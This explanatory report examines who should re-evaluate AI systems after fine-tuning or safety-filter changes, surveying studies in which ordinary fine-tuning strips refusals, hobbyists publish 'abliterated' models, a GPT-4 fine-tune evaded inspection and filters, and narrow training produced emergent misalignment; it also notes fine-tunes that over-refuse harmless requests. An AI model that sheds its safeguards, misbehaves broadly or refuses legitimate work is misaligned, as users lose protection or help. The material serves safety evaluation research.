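# Who can evaluate a modified AI component: developers who fine-tune models or alter safety filters

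## What gets modified in an AI system, and who does it?

A foundation model is an AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. Relatively few organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, train such models from scratch. Many more companies, researchers and hobbyists modify finished models. Some train a model further on their own material, while others change the software that screens its inputs and outputs.

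The upstream developer is the organisation that trained the original model. A modifier is anyone who trains another party's model further (fine-tuning) or changes the safety filters around it. Upstream developers commonly test a model for dangerous or unreliable behaviour before they release it, and customers and regulators rely on the results. A modification puts those results in doubt, sometimes slightly and sometimes badly, and it is often unclear who should test again.

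### The parts of a deployed system

A chatbot or medical assistant is a system made of several parts, one of which is the model. The core of the model is its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, used to calculate how likely each possible next fragment of text is, given the text so far. The system produces an answer by repeating that calculation, one fragment at a time.

Late in a model's development, the upstream developer trains it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining, until it refuses such requests on its own. The model has no separate refusal module. Its refusals depend on the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and pharmacology, so further training on any subject can disturb them along with everything else.

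The remaining parts are outside the weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the deployer (the organisation that offers the finished system to users) places before every conversation. Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input, so an answer can draw on this year's drug formulary even if training ended last year. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as a dosage calculator or a patient-record system. Safety filters are separate classifiers or rules that screen requests before they reach the model (input filters) or answers before they reach the user (output filters).

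A typical classifier filter gives a text x a score s(x) between 0 and 1 for each category of concern, such as weapons, self-harm or drugs. It blocks the text when s(x) is above the filter threshold τ. A harmless text that scores above τ produces a false block. Raising τ reduces false blocks but lets more harmful text through. Refusal training and a filter can each stop the same request, and a user who gets a polite "no" often cannot tell which one did.

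### Fine-tuning and filter changes

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, define fine-tuning as further training after the main training run, typically on a much smaller dataset and often to bring out specific capabilities. They cite work by Davidson and colleagues in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the modifier ends up with a complete new set of weights as large as the original. The modifier needs hardware with enough memory for the model and for the gradients and optimizer state used in training, which usually take several times as much memory as the model alone.

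A low-rank adapter avoids most of that expense. The modifier freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. Training changes only A and B. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 8, that means 65,536 trainable numbers in place of about 16.8 million, or 0.4%. The adapter is a small file that people can share, remove or swap. A small file does not imply a small change in behaviour, since BA can shift every entry of W. Williams and colleagues also point to experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened a model's safeguards by accident.

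Changing a safety filter does not change the model's weights. The modifier can adjust the filter's threshold, add or delete a category, edit the written policy that some filters apply, replace the filter, or remove it. Some of these changes take seconds, because a threshold is one number in a settings file. They are also easy to miss, because the model file still matches the one that the upstream developer tested, even if the system now answers a whole class of requests that it used to block.

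A filter may itself be a neural network, which a modifier can also fine-tune. This still counts as a filter change because the main model stays the same. Ready-made filters circulate widely. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) surveyed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing models. The most downloaded was a detector of explicit images.

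Modifiers also quantise models (store the weights at lower numerical precision so they can run on cheaper hardware), merge the weights of several models into one, or write programs that chain many model calls together. Williams and colleagues use "downstream developer" for anyone who alters another party's model in any such way. Fine-tuning and filter changes deserve separate treatment because they act directly on refusals and filters, the main safeguards that stop a system from answering harmful requests.

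### A medical example

In this hypothetical case, a medical-software firm wants an assistant that summarises patient records and answers doctors' prescribing questions. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run, and trains a low-rank adapter on clinical notes so the model can handle hospital abbreviations. It also installs the input filter that the developer publishes with the model.

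In trials, the doctors complain that the filter blocks their questions. One asks for the highest safe dose of fentanyl for a patient who already takes a benzodiazepine, and the filter blocks the question because its wording resembles a request from someone planning misuse. The question scores 0.7 in the drugs category, above the threshold of 0.5. The firm raises the threshold to 0.8, so the doctor gets an answer. Harmful drug-related requests that score between 0.5 and 0.8 now get answers too, unless the model itself refuses.

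There are legitimate reasons for both changes, and real projects resemble the first. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that researchers in Lausanne built an open medical model with the Red Cross and tuned it to the organisation's humanitarian guidelines, and that clinical trials are in preparation in Switzerland and Tanzania.

### Who makes the changes

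| Actor | What it does | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | Trains the foundation model and decides how to release it | The publisher of the open-weight model and its filter |
| Host | Stores a model for others to download, or runs it on its servers | The hub that offers the download; then the medical-software firm, which runs the assistant |
| Modifier | Fine-tunes another party's model or changes the filters around it | The medical-software firm |
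| Deployer | Puts the finished system in front of users | A hospital group that buys the assistant |
| User | Sends requests and acts on the answers | The hospital's doctors |
| Outside evaluator | Tests a model or system that it did not build, change or deploy | A university team that the hospital group hires |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. Williams and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which develops the GPT models and also runs a store for applications built on them. The medical-software firm is both modifier and host, and if it sold subscriptions directly to doctors, it would also be the deployer. An organisation can also take on a new role without anyone announcing it. If the hospital group's technicians later raise the filter threshold to 0.9, the group becomes a second modifier, and the firm's tests no longer apply to the system the doctors use.

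A modifier's access determines what it can change. A customer who reaches a model through an interface sends requests to the host's servers and never holds the weights. If the host offers fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, and the host runs the training and gives the customer access to the result. The customer can adjust only the filters that the host exposes as settings. The host can inspect the training examples and keep its own filters in place, but these controls are imperfect. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's interface to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, and got past both the data inspection and the filters.

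Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain or edit any of them and run the model without a filter. The upstream developer usually won't know, and has no practical way to undo the changes. If the medical-software firm had rented a closed model instead, it might have needed the host's permission to loosen the drug filter, and the host would at least have known about the change.

### How many modified models there are

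Nobody has a full count of modified AI systems, because firms that fine-tune a model through an interface or change a filter inside their own product leave no public record. Model hubs give a partial view. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, counting both originals and derivatives.

Counts of derivative models vary with the definition. The best documented family is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Hugging Face报告*, put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 170,000 on December 1, drawing on Hugging Face's autumn survey. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's August survey, gave 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had over 300,000. Some of the gap is probably due to differences in what each party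 counts. In its spring survey, Hugging Face (2026) found more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but more than 200,000 when it counted every model with a Qwen tag.

Most of these models have almost no users. The financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* that, according to the August survey, 85.6% of the hub's models had been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Far fewer modifications therefore reach many people than the headline counts suggest, which matters for any proposal to make modifiers test their work.

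A modified model can itself be modified. Laufer and colleagues traced the family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and found 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantisation, and only two of the fine-tunes had derivatives of their own. Some chains elsewhere on the hub ran to nearly 40 generations. Longpre and colleagues, in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from an original. Whoever made the version immediately before such a model was also a modifier, and may know little about how the original developer trained or tested the weights.

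Both people and software agents make these changes. In Hugging Face's spring survey, developers unaffiliated with a company or institution accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. 凤凰网 reported that in September 2026 about one in seven new repositories on the hub came from a client that identified itself as an AI agent.

Some modifiers remove safeguards on purpose and advertise it. Four of the 30 models at the top of Hugging Face's trending list in late October had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. "Abliterated" is hobbyists' jargon for a model whose weights have been edited to suppress refusals. Hugging Face listed 2.18 million downloads for one of the four, a version of a Qwen image model. A duty to evaluate would mean something quite different for that model's maker than for the medical-software firm, which wants its assistant to stay safe and may not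 notice that it has become less safe.

### What an evaluation describes

A component evaluation tests one part on its own, such as the model without its filters, or the filter on a list of sample requests. A system evaluation tests the assembled system as people use it. Good results on the parts do not guarantee a good result for the whole. Suppose a filter stops 90 of 100 harmful requests, and the model on its own refuses 90 of the same 100. If the failures are unrelated, about one of the 100 requests gets an answer. If the filter and the model fail on the same ten requests, all ten get answers. Separate tests of the filter and the model give the same scores in both cases, and they reveal the difference only if someone compares the failures request by request.

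Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that current audits mostly examine foundation models and their components in isolation, or treat whole applications as black boxes, and so miss how the components interact. In their example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A retrieval system adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside classification service labels the combination a mental health crisis, and a moment of stress leads to a formal report. A system evaluation could catch the bad outcome but would not necessarily locate the cause. They note that typically no single party can observe all the components, since each sees mainly what it manages.

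Any such result applies only to the version and configuration tested, including the weights, the filter and its threshold, the system prompt, and the documents and tools. If any of these changes, the result describes the previous system, though it may still be a good guide to the new one. Correcting a spelling mistake in a system prompt will rarely matter, and retesting after every edit would be unreasonable. But the size of an edit is a poor measure of its effect, as both the adapter and the one-number threshold show, so a modifier cannot safely decide from the edit alone whether the old result still applies.

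The medical case has four possible configurations, because the firm made two changes and either could exist without the other. The upstream developer tested the original weights with the original filter, but the doctors use the adapted weights with the loosened filter. If the firm tests the adapter only with the old filter, and the new threshold only with the old model, it can miss failures in the combination the doctors use. In the first test, the strict filter may block requests that the adapted model refuses less reliably. In the second, the original model may refuse requests that the looser filter lets through.

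Customers often lack the information to notice any of this. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card, the document that describes its uses and limits, is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derived models' cards contain wording typical of automatically generated text. The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) reports that vendors of commercial products are often unwilling or unable to list the AI components in what they sell, and that standard inventories of software parts often leave models out. It advises organisations not to extend their approval of one model version to later releases. This advice concerns licence terms, but it applies at least as well to safety results. A hospital can follow it only if someone tells it that the version has changed.

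## What does fine-tuning do to a model's earlier safety results?

Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can make a model answer harmful requests that the original refused. Researchers have reported this effect since 2023 in models from several developers, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports it in audio models. Some fine-tuned models lose most of their refusals, others barely change, and a few refuse harmful requests more reliably than the original. A modifier therefore cannot rely on the upstream developer's safety results, even after subtracting a standard amount.

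Most of the studies compare a model's answers before and after fine-tuning. The researchers give the original model and the fine-tuned one the same list of harmful requests, and a judge, usually another language model, labels each answer. The share of answers labeled harmful is the harmful-answer rate (papers also call it the harmfulness rate or the attack success rate). Each study uses its own requests, judge and definition of harm, so changes within a study are more informative than comparisons between studies.

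### Early results with ordinary data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, then among the leading closed and open models. They fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and on Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI's or Meta's rules prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. The harmful-answer rate is the share of answers that received the worst grade.

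Fine-tuning on one pass through Alpaca raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Fine-tuning on Dolly led to slightly lower final rates of 23.9% and 12.1%. Qi and colleagues trained Llama with the officially recommended settings, so careless training does not explain its results. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than refusals in other categories, so an average over all categories can hide a large loss in the one that matters most to a particular deployer.

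Models generally gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning with higher learning rates, which move the weights further in each update, or smaller batches, which base each update on fewer examples. Extra passes through the data did not always have this effect, probably because overtrained models became worse at answering any request, including harmful ones. People who want to remove a model's refusals can usually do it cheaply, and the accidental losses in these experiments were smaller than the deliberate ones.

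### Other models, data and training methods

Several of the same researchers returned to the question the next year. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on narrow tasks, including summaries of chat conversations, database queries and school maths problems. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, then used newer models to compare full fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. A selection of harmful-answer rates from the three papers:

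| Study | Model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Chat summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | School maths | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Chat summaries | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, full | 6.2% | 75.4% |
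| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples, adapter | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples, adapter | 7.3% | 9.1% |

Llama-2 and Gemma are about the same size and were fine-tuned on the same summaries, but only Llama-2 lost many of its refusals. A small amount of training can also cause a large change. The 100 examples that took Llama-3.1 to 75.4% amount to about 25 weight updates, which is probably too little training to reach any legal compute threshold.

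Part of that collapse probably reflects overly aggressive training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, Llama-3.1's score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on the 100 examples. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples reduced it to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A competent modifier would notice and discard such a model. The adapter trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying for ordinary practice, because the model still scored 65.3% on MMLU but answered nearly half of the harmful requests. The medical-software firm, with an adapter and perhaps thousands of clinical notes, is closer to this case than to the 100-example one.

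A perfect safety score before fine-tuning does not protect a model either. Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 additional refusal training on 256 examples, which reduced its harmful-answer rate to zero. Training on the same 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 85.7% with full fine-tuning and 24.5% with an adapter, both higher than for the model without the additional refusal training. A version given about 10,000 additional refusal examples also started at zero, and its rate rose to 59.6% with full fine-tuning. The upstream developer's test measures how often a model refuses, so it does not show how well those refusals will survive further training.

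### Variation between runs

All these figures have a margin of error, which many researchers do not measure because repeated training is expensive. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) at the National Research Council of Canada set out to measure it for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral's Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Alpaca and Dolly, using adapters and 14,624 examples each time. They ran each of the four combinations five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They saved each model after each of five passes through the data. Ten further runs on answers generated by Llama brought the total to 150 fine-tuned versions.

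The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories, with a fine-tuned Mistral model as the judge. Every combination fulfilled substantially more of the requests than the original model did. But even when the modifier's choices were identical, changing the random seed could move the result by nine percentage points. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, the least harmful Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests and the most harmful fulfilled 82%, a difference of about 40 requests.

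Five tests of the same model gave different results at a temperature of 0.7, where temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters into each answer. The results usually varied more for fine-tuned models than for originals. When asked to write insults about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama rebuked the user in one test and produced xenophobic abuse in another. Llama was also more harmful on average at 0.7 than at zero, while Mistral showed no clear difference. Evaluators have to repeat both the training and the questions to distinguish a real change from chance.

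Fraser and colleagues describe both open models as instruction-tuned, but they link to Meta's and Mistral's base versions, which were not instruction-tuned and have much less refusal behaviour to lose. If they used those versions, the study is better evidence of how much results vary than of how much refusal training an adapter undoes.

### Fine-tunes that people have published

Laboratory experiments mostly use the same few datasets, but the models on public hubs have been trained in many different ways. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited some of these models as background for a repair method they propose. In January 2026 they collected 2,688 derivatives of the four most fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face with one to two billion weights. A keyword search of the model cards narrowed these to about 1,300. They then used a language model to check whether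 each card documented the task, the training method, the dataset and any safety measures, and only 65 cards documented all four. They picked a varied set by hand from the better-documented models and kept two families, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, for the main test.

The audit therefore cannot show how common safety loss is on the hub, but it does show what happened to particular models that real people trained. Han and Takahashi compared each one with the official instruction-tuned model of its family on 15 public benchmarks, which they combined into scores from 0 to 100. One score covers harmful requests, and another covers harmless requests that look risky, which the model should answer. These are the changes, in points, for ten of the fine-tunes. A minus sign means the fine-tune scored worse than the official model.

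| Fine-tune | Purpose or data | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama-3.2-1B* | | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, content-safety data | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −0.9 |
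| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step answers | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| *Qwen3-1.7B* | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Instructions, harmful data | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | Checking text against rules | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling software tools | +18.5 | −29.7 |

Han and Takahashi report an average loss of 4.9 points on harmful requests for the Llama family. That average includes Meta's base model, which has had no instruction tuning, and a model whose maker deliberately removed its refusals. Without those two, the average loss is 3.3 points, which probably still overstates the effect of fine-tuning. Two of the remaining models, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, were most likely built from the base model, so they would never have had Meta's refusal training to lose. In the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, the weights of these two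 models differ from those of the official instruction-tuned model by 18.3%, exactly as much as the base model's do, while no other Llama fine-tune differs by more than 3.8%. The remaining four fine-tunes lost 0.6 points on average, and one of them, Vikhr-Instruct, became clearly safer with almost no increase in unnecessary refusals.

A model can score as safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained 18.5 points on harmful requests but lost 29.7 on harmless ones, so much of its improvement may come from refusing requests of every kind. All four Qwen fine-tunes refused more harmless requests than the official model. A hospital whose assistant behaved this way would see a better safety result but get less useful answers.

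Small differences between scores in the audit deserve little weight. Each score depends on the majority vote of three language models, and Han and Takahashi found that all three agreed 22% of the time. The judges also tended to classify anything short of a refusal as harmful. For example, when one larger coding model replied to a request with a string of punctuation marks and digits, most of the judges classified the reply as a successful attack.

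### Emergent misalignment

The coding models in the audit trained on ordinary programming material. Fraser and colleagues recount that in 2025 Betley and colleagues instead fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, and it then misbehaved on many questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for this broad change in behaviour after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour.

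Emergent misalignment is a different problem from lost refusals. A model with weakened refusals is dangerous mainly when someone asks it for something harmful, and testing it with a list of harmful requests will usually reveal the change. Emergent misalignment can appear in answers to innocent questions, so a modifier could run a thorough refusal test and still miss it.

Insecure code is not a harmless dataset, and Fraser and colleagues place the experiment between accidental and malicious fine-tuning. But a modifier can have flawed data without knowing it. If the clinical notes in the medical example contained many dangerous prescriptions, the firm would expect its assistant to give worse prescribing advice. Betley and colleagues' result is a reason to check the assistant's other behaviour too. In a 2025 follow-up cited by Guo and colleagues, Giordani offers one explanation, which is that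 narrow training can disturb internal dimensions that a model also uses for safe behaviour elsewhere.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

Why would a collection of recipes and essay questions affect refusals at all? One explanation starts from the order in which a model writes. The probability of an answer with tokens (words or parts of words) y₁ to yₙ, given a request x, is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

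The probability of a harmful answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Refusal training can make the answer very unlikely by reducing only the first few of these probabilities. If the model nearly always opens with "I cannot", it rarely generates the harmful continuation, so training puts little pressure on the later probabilities.

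Qi and colleagues (2024) found good evidence that refusal training mainly changes the beginning of a model's answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has refusal training, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful requests. The version of Llama-2-7B without refusal training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers forced every answer to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The model could therefore complete a refusal without having been trained to refuse. The two versions' token probabilities also differed most at the beginning of the answer.

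Ordinary fine-tuning examples consist of a request followed directly by an answer. Training on them makes answer-like openings more likely, and if the model opens its reply to a harmful request that way, the later factors do little to stop it. To test this account, Qi and colleagues changed the training procedure so that fine-tuning could barely alter the first five tokens. They multiplied each token's contribution to the update by a weight:

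wₜ = 2σ(βₜΔₜ), where Δₜ = log p_original(yₜ) − log p_new(yₜ) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here p_original and p_new are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to the training token at position t. The two models are identical at the start, so Δₜ is 0, the weight is 1 and training proceeds as normal. As the fine-tuned model makes the token more likely than the original did, the weight shrinks, and it shrinks faster when βₜ is larger. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When the fine-tuned model gives a token ten times its original probability, the weight is about 2% if βₜ is 2 and 89% if βₜ is 0.1.

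With this change, Llama-2's harmful-answer rate after training on chat summaries was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and its summaries scored only slightly lower for quality (50.1 against 51.7). Protecting the opening preserved most of the refusals, which strongly supports the account, at least for this model. But the account is incomplete, because Gemma's refusals were just as stereotyped and ordinary fine-tuning hardly affected them. Gemma opened with "I am unable" on 96.7% of harmful requests.

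Developers can also train refusals to extend further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, averaged over three models. There is some evidence that such training helps refusals survive later fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama-2 to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, and it lost less safety than the ordinary version when they fine-tuned both on harmless data.

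### Overlap with safety-relevant directions

Another explanation looks at the weights instead of the words. Let L(θ) be a model's safety loss, a number that rises as correct refusals become less likely, and let fine-tuning move the weights θ by a small amount δ. Then, approximately,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of the safety loss (the direction in which it rises fastest) and H describes its curvature. An update that improves the new task may happen to point along g, and then g·δ is positive and refusals weaken. Researchers call this gradient conflict. It suggests a practical remedy, which is to find the training examples that overlap most with harmful behaviour and leave them out.

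Guo and colleagues ranked fine-tuning examples by conflict, using two published methods. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1 had a harmful-answer rate of 76.2%. With the 100 lowest-conflict examples, the rate was 52.7% under one ranking and 66.7% under the other. In one of their six comparisons, the low-conflict examples reduced safety more than random ones did. Conflict evidently affects how much safety a model loses, but a developer who removes the highest-conflict examples can still produce a model that answers more than half of harmful requests.

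Developers will also find it hard to guess from a dataset's content how much it will damage a model's safety. Fraser and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most harm. Yet of the three narrow tasks in the 2024 experiments on Llama-2, school maths did the least harm.

The curvature term may explain why low-conflict data still does damage. If refusals depend on a few directions in which the safety loss curves sharply, even a small movement along them matters, whatever the value of g·δ. Guo and colleagues estimated the curvature before and after training on 100 examples. In one component of the last layer, the highest curvature for refusals was 11.2 times as large after training, compared with 1.2 times for a science-question task. This fits the finding that the model lost much more of its refusal behavior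 than its science knowledge. But they observed the increase after the damage, so it may be an effect of the damage rather than its cause.

The audit of public fine-tunes found little evidence that a modifier can predict the damage from the weights alone, as might be possible if overlap were the main cause. The modifier therefore has to run the model and look at its answers. Han and Takahashi estimated a "refusal direction" for each model from the difference between its average internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. In the smaller models, the changes to the weights lined up with the original refusal direction hardly more than random changes would. The amount the direction turned was only weakly related to a model's overall losses (rank correlation of about −0.23 across 12 models), and some models that kept the direction almost intact still did badly.

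### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, because both depend on the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Qi and colleagues suggested it in 2023 as a possible reason that fine-tuned models stop refusing harmful requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) includes a related idea, elasticity, in its survey of explanations. Under this explanation, further training lets a model's earlier behaviour return because its original training used much more data than its safety training.

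In ten additional runs, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the human answers with answers from Llama-3.2-1B itself, then fine-tuned Llama on them. With the same adapter and training settings, the resulting model was far less harmful than when it was trained on human answers. After one pass through the Dolly version, it was slightly safer than the original model. Most of the loss of safety seems to come from the novelty of the training material, as forgetting predicts. The account based on opening tokens also predicts this, since training a model on its own answers should do little to change how its responses begin.

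Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning suppressed the ability to refuse harmful requests rather than erasing it. After full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, just 10 safety examples brought the harmful-answer rate back to 0%, whereas a model that had lost the ability would need extensive retraining. In the version of Llama with about 10,000 additional refusal examples, starting each answer with "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any retraining.

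They also copied the last layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original's preference for refusal words over compliant ones. This result is less informative than it looks because the last layer's state almost directly determines the next word, so most explanations would predict the same result.

Forgetting in the stricter sense may begin with longer training. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, both refusals and general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, had collapsed. Even then, 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusals, so a modifier who finds the problem may be able to fix it with few examples. Repair is not always so complete, though. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the Alpaca dataset in 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-answer rate after training was 21.8%, compared with 31.8% without them and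 5.5% before fine-tuning. Using 1,000 safety examples did no better.

### Do the results carry over to frontier models?

Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with one to eight billion weights, many of them one or more generations old. Guo and colleagues say they do not know whether their findings hold for the largest current models. There are reasons to expect that some will. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a leading commercial model in 2023, refused less often after ordinary fine-tuning, and large models, like small ones, have no separate refusal module. Newer training styles may add to the risk. Fraser and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues that found larger increases in safety and privacy risks from fine-tuning on long chains of reasoning.

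Model size alone does not seem to determine how fine-tuning affects safety. Han and Takahashi audited four fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B and four of Qwen3.5-27B. On harmful requests, the 8B fine-tunes were on average 1.4 points better than the official version, and the 27B fine-tunes were 2.3 points worse. Individual results ranged from an 11.9-point gain, for a model that Nvidia built to detect unsafe content, to a 13.3-point loss, for a model trained on programming exercises. With so few models and such different training, these averages do not show a trend with size.

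Results from small models may not predict how fine-tuning affects closed frontier models, because the developer can control the process. A developer that offers fine-tuning through an interface can add safety data, inspect the result or refuse to release it. In 2025 Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's interface to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly. The fine-tuned models fulfilled fewer harmful requests on average than the original, although the results varied widely. OpenAI's log showed that each model was checked against its usage policies before becoming available. Fraser and colleagues suspected that OpenAI applied further safeguards during training or use, but they could not identify them from outside.

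GPT-4o-mini's fine-tuned versions refused more often than the original, but some of their few harmful answers were nastier than anything the original had produced, including a death threat against a voter. A customer who checked only the refusal rate would have concluded that fine-tuning had made the model safer in every respect.

Many developers fine-tune small open models because these run on ordinary hardware, and a firm that adapts an 8-billion-weight model is using one much like those in these experiments. A firm that fine-tunes a frontier model through an interface also has good reason to test it again, but these studies don't show how large a change to expect.

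## How does a safety filter change the system around it?

A fine-tuned model may answer harmful requests that the original refused, but in many systems users reach the model only through other components, such as filters. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described how they screen live traffic. A filter in front of the fine-tuned model may block most of the requests that the model no longer refuses. It also blocks some harmless requests, takes time and computing power, and in some products switches the user to a different model. A developer who adjusts the filter can change all of these effects at once.

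### From request to answer

In a system with filters on both sides of the model, a request goes through these steps:

1. The input filter scores the request. If any score is above the threshold, the model never receives the request.
2. If the request passes, the model either refuses it or begins an answer.
3. The output filter scores the answer in the same way.
4. The user gets the answer, a refusal or a substitute.

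A filter may output little more than a verdict. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight filter that returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and the name of the highest-scoring category. Other software determines how the system responds. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, lists several options besides blocking, including changing the answer, ending the session and sending the exchange to a human reviewer.

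Scoring an answer is awkward because chatbots display text while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic output filter that estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as an estimate exceeds the threshold, but it cannot take back the words the user has already read. Since one high score ends the answer, a longer answer also gives the filter more chances to stop it by mistake.

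Anthropic's later system reads more than the text of the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request that led to it. They also use a linear probe, which reads the guarded model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it writes. In its simplest form, the probe's score at token t is

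sₜ = σ(w·aₜ + b)

where aₜ is the list of activations at that token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To stop one odd token from triggering a block, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's output over neighbouring tokens before applying σ. A probe is very cheap because the model has already done most of the work. By their estimate, a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

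### Two safeguards in a row

Let c be the filter's catch rate, the share of harmful requests that it blocks. Let r be the model's refusal rate on the harmful requests that passed the filter. A harmful request gets a harmful answer only if both safeguards fail:

P(harmful answer | harmful request) = (1 − c) × (1 − r)

An output filter adds a third factor, 1 − o, where o is the share of the remaining harmful answers that it blocks.

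The formula is exact only if r is measured on harmful requests that passed the filter. Many of these requests got through because their wording looks innocent, and the same wording may get past the model's refusal training. An evaluator who measures r on a general list of harmful requests may therefore overestimate the system's safety. To avoid this, the evaluator can run the list through the filter first and count the model's refusals only on the requests that pass.

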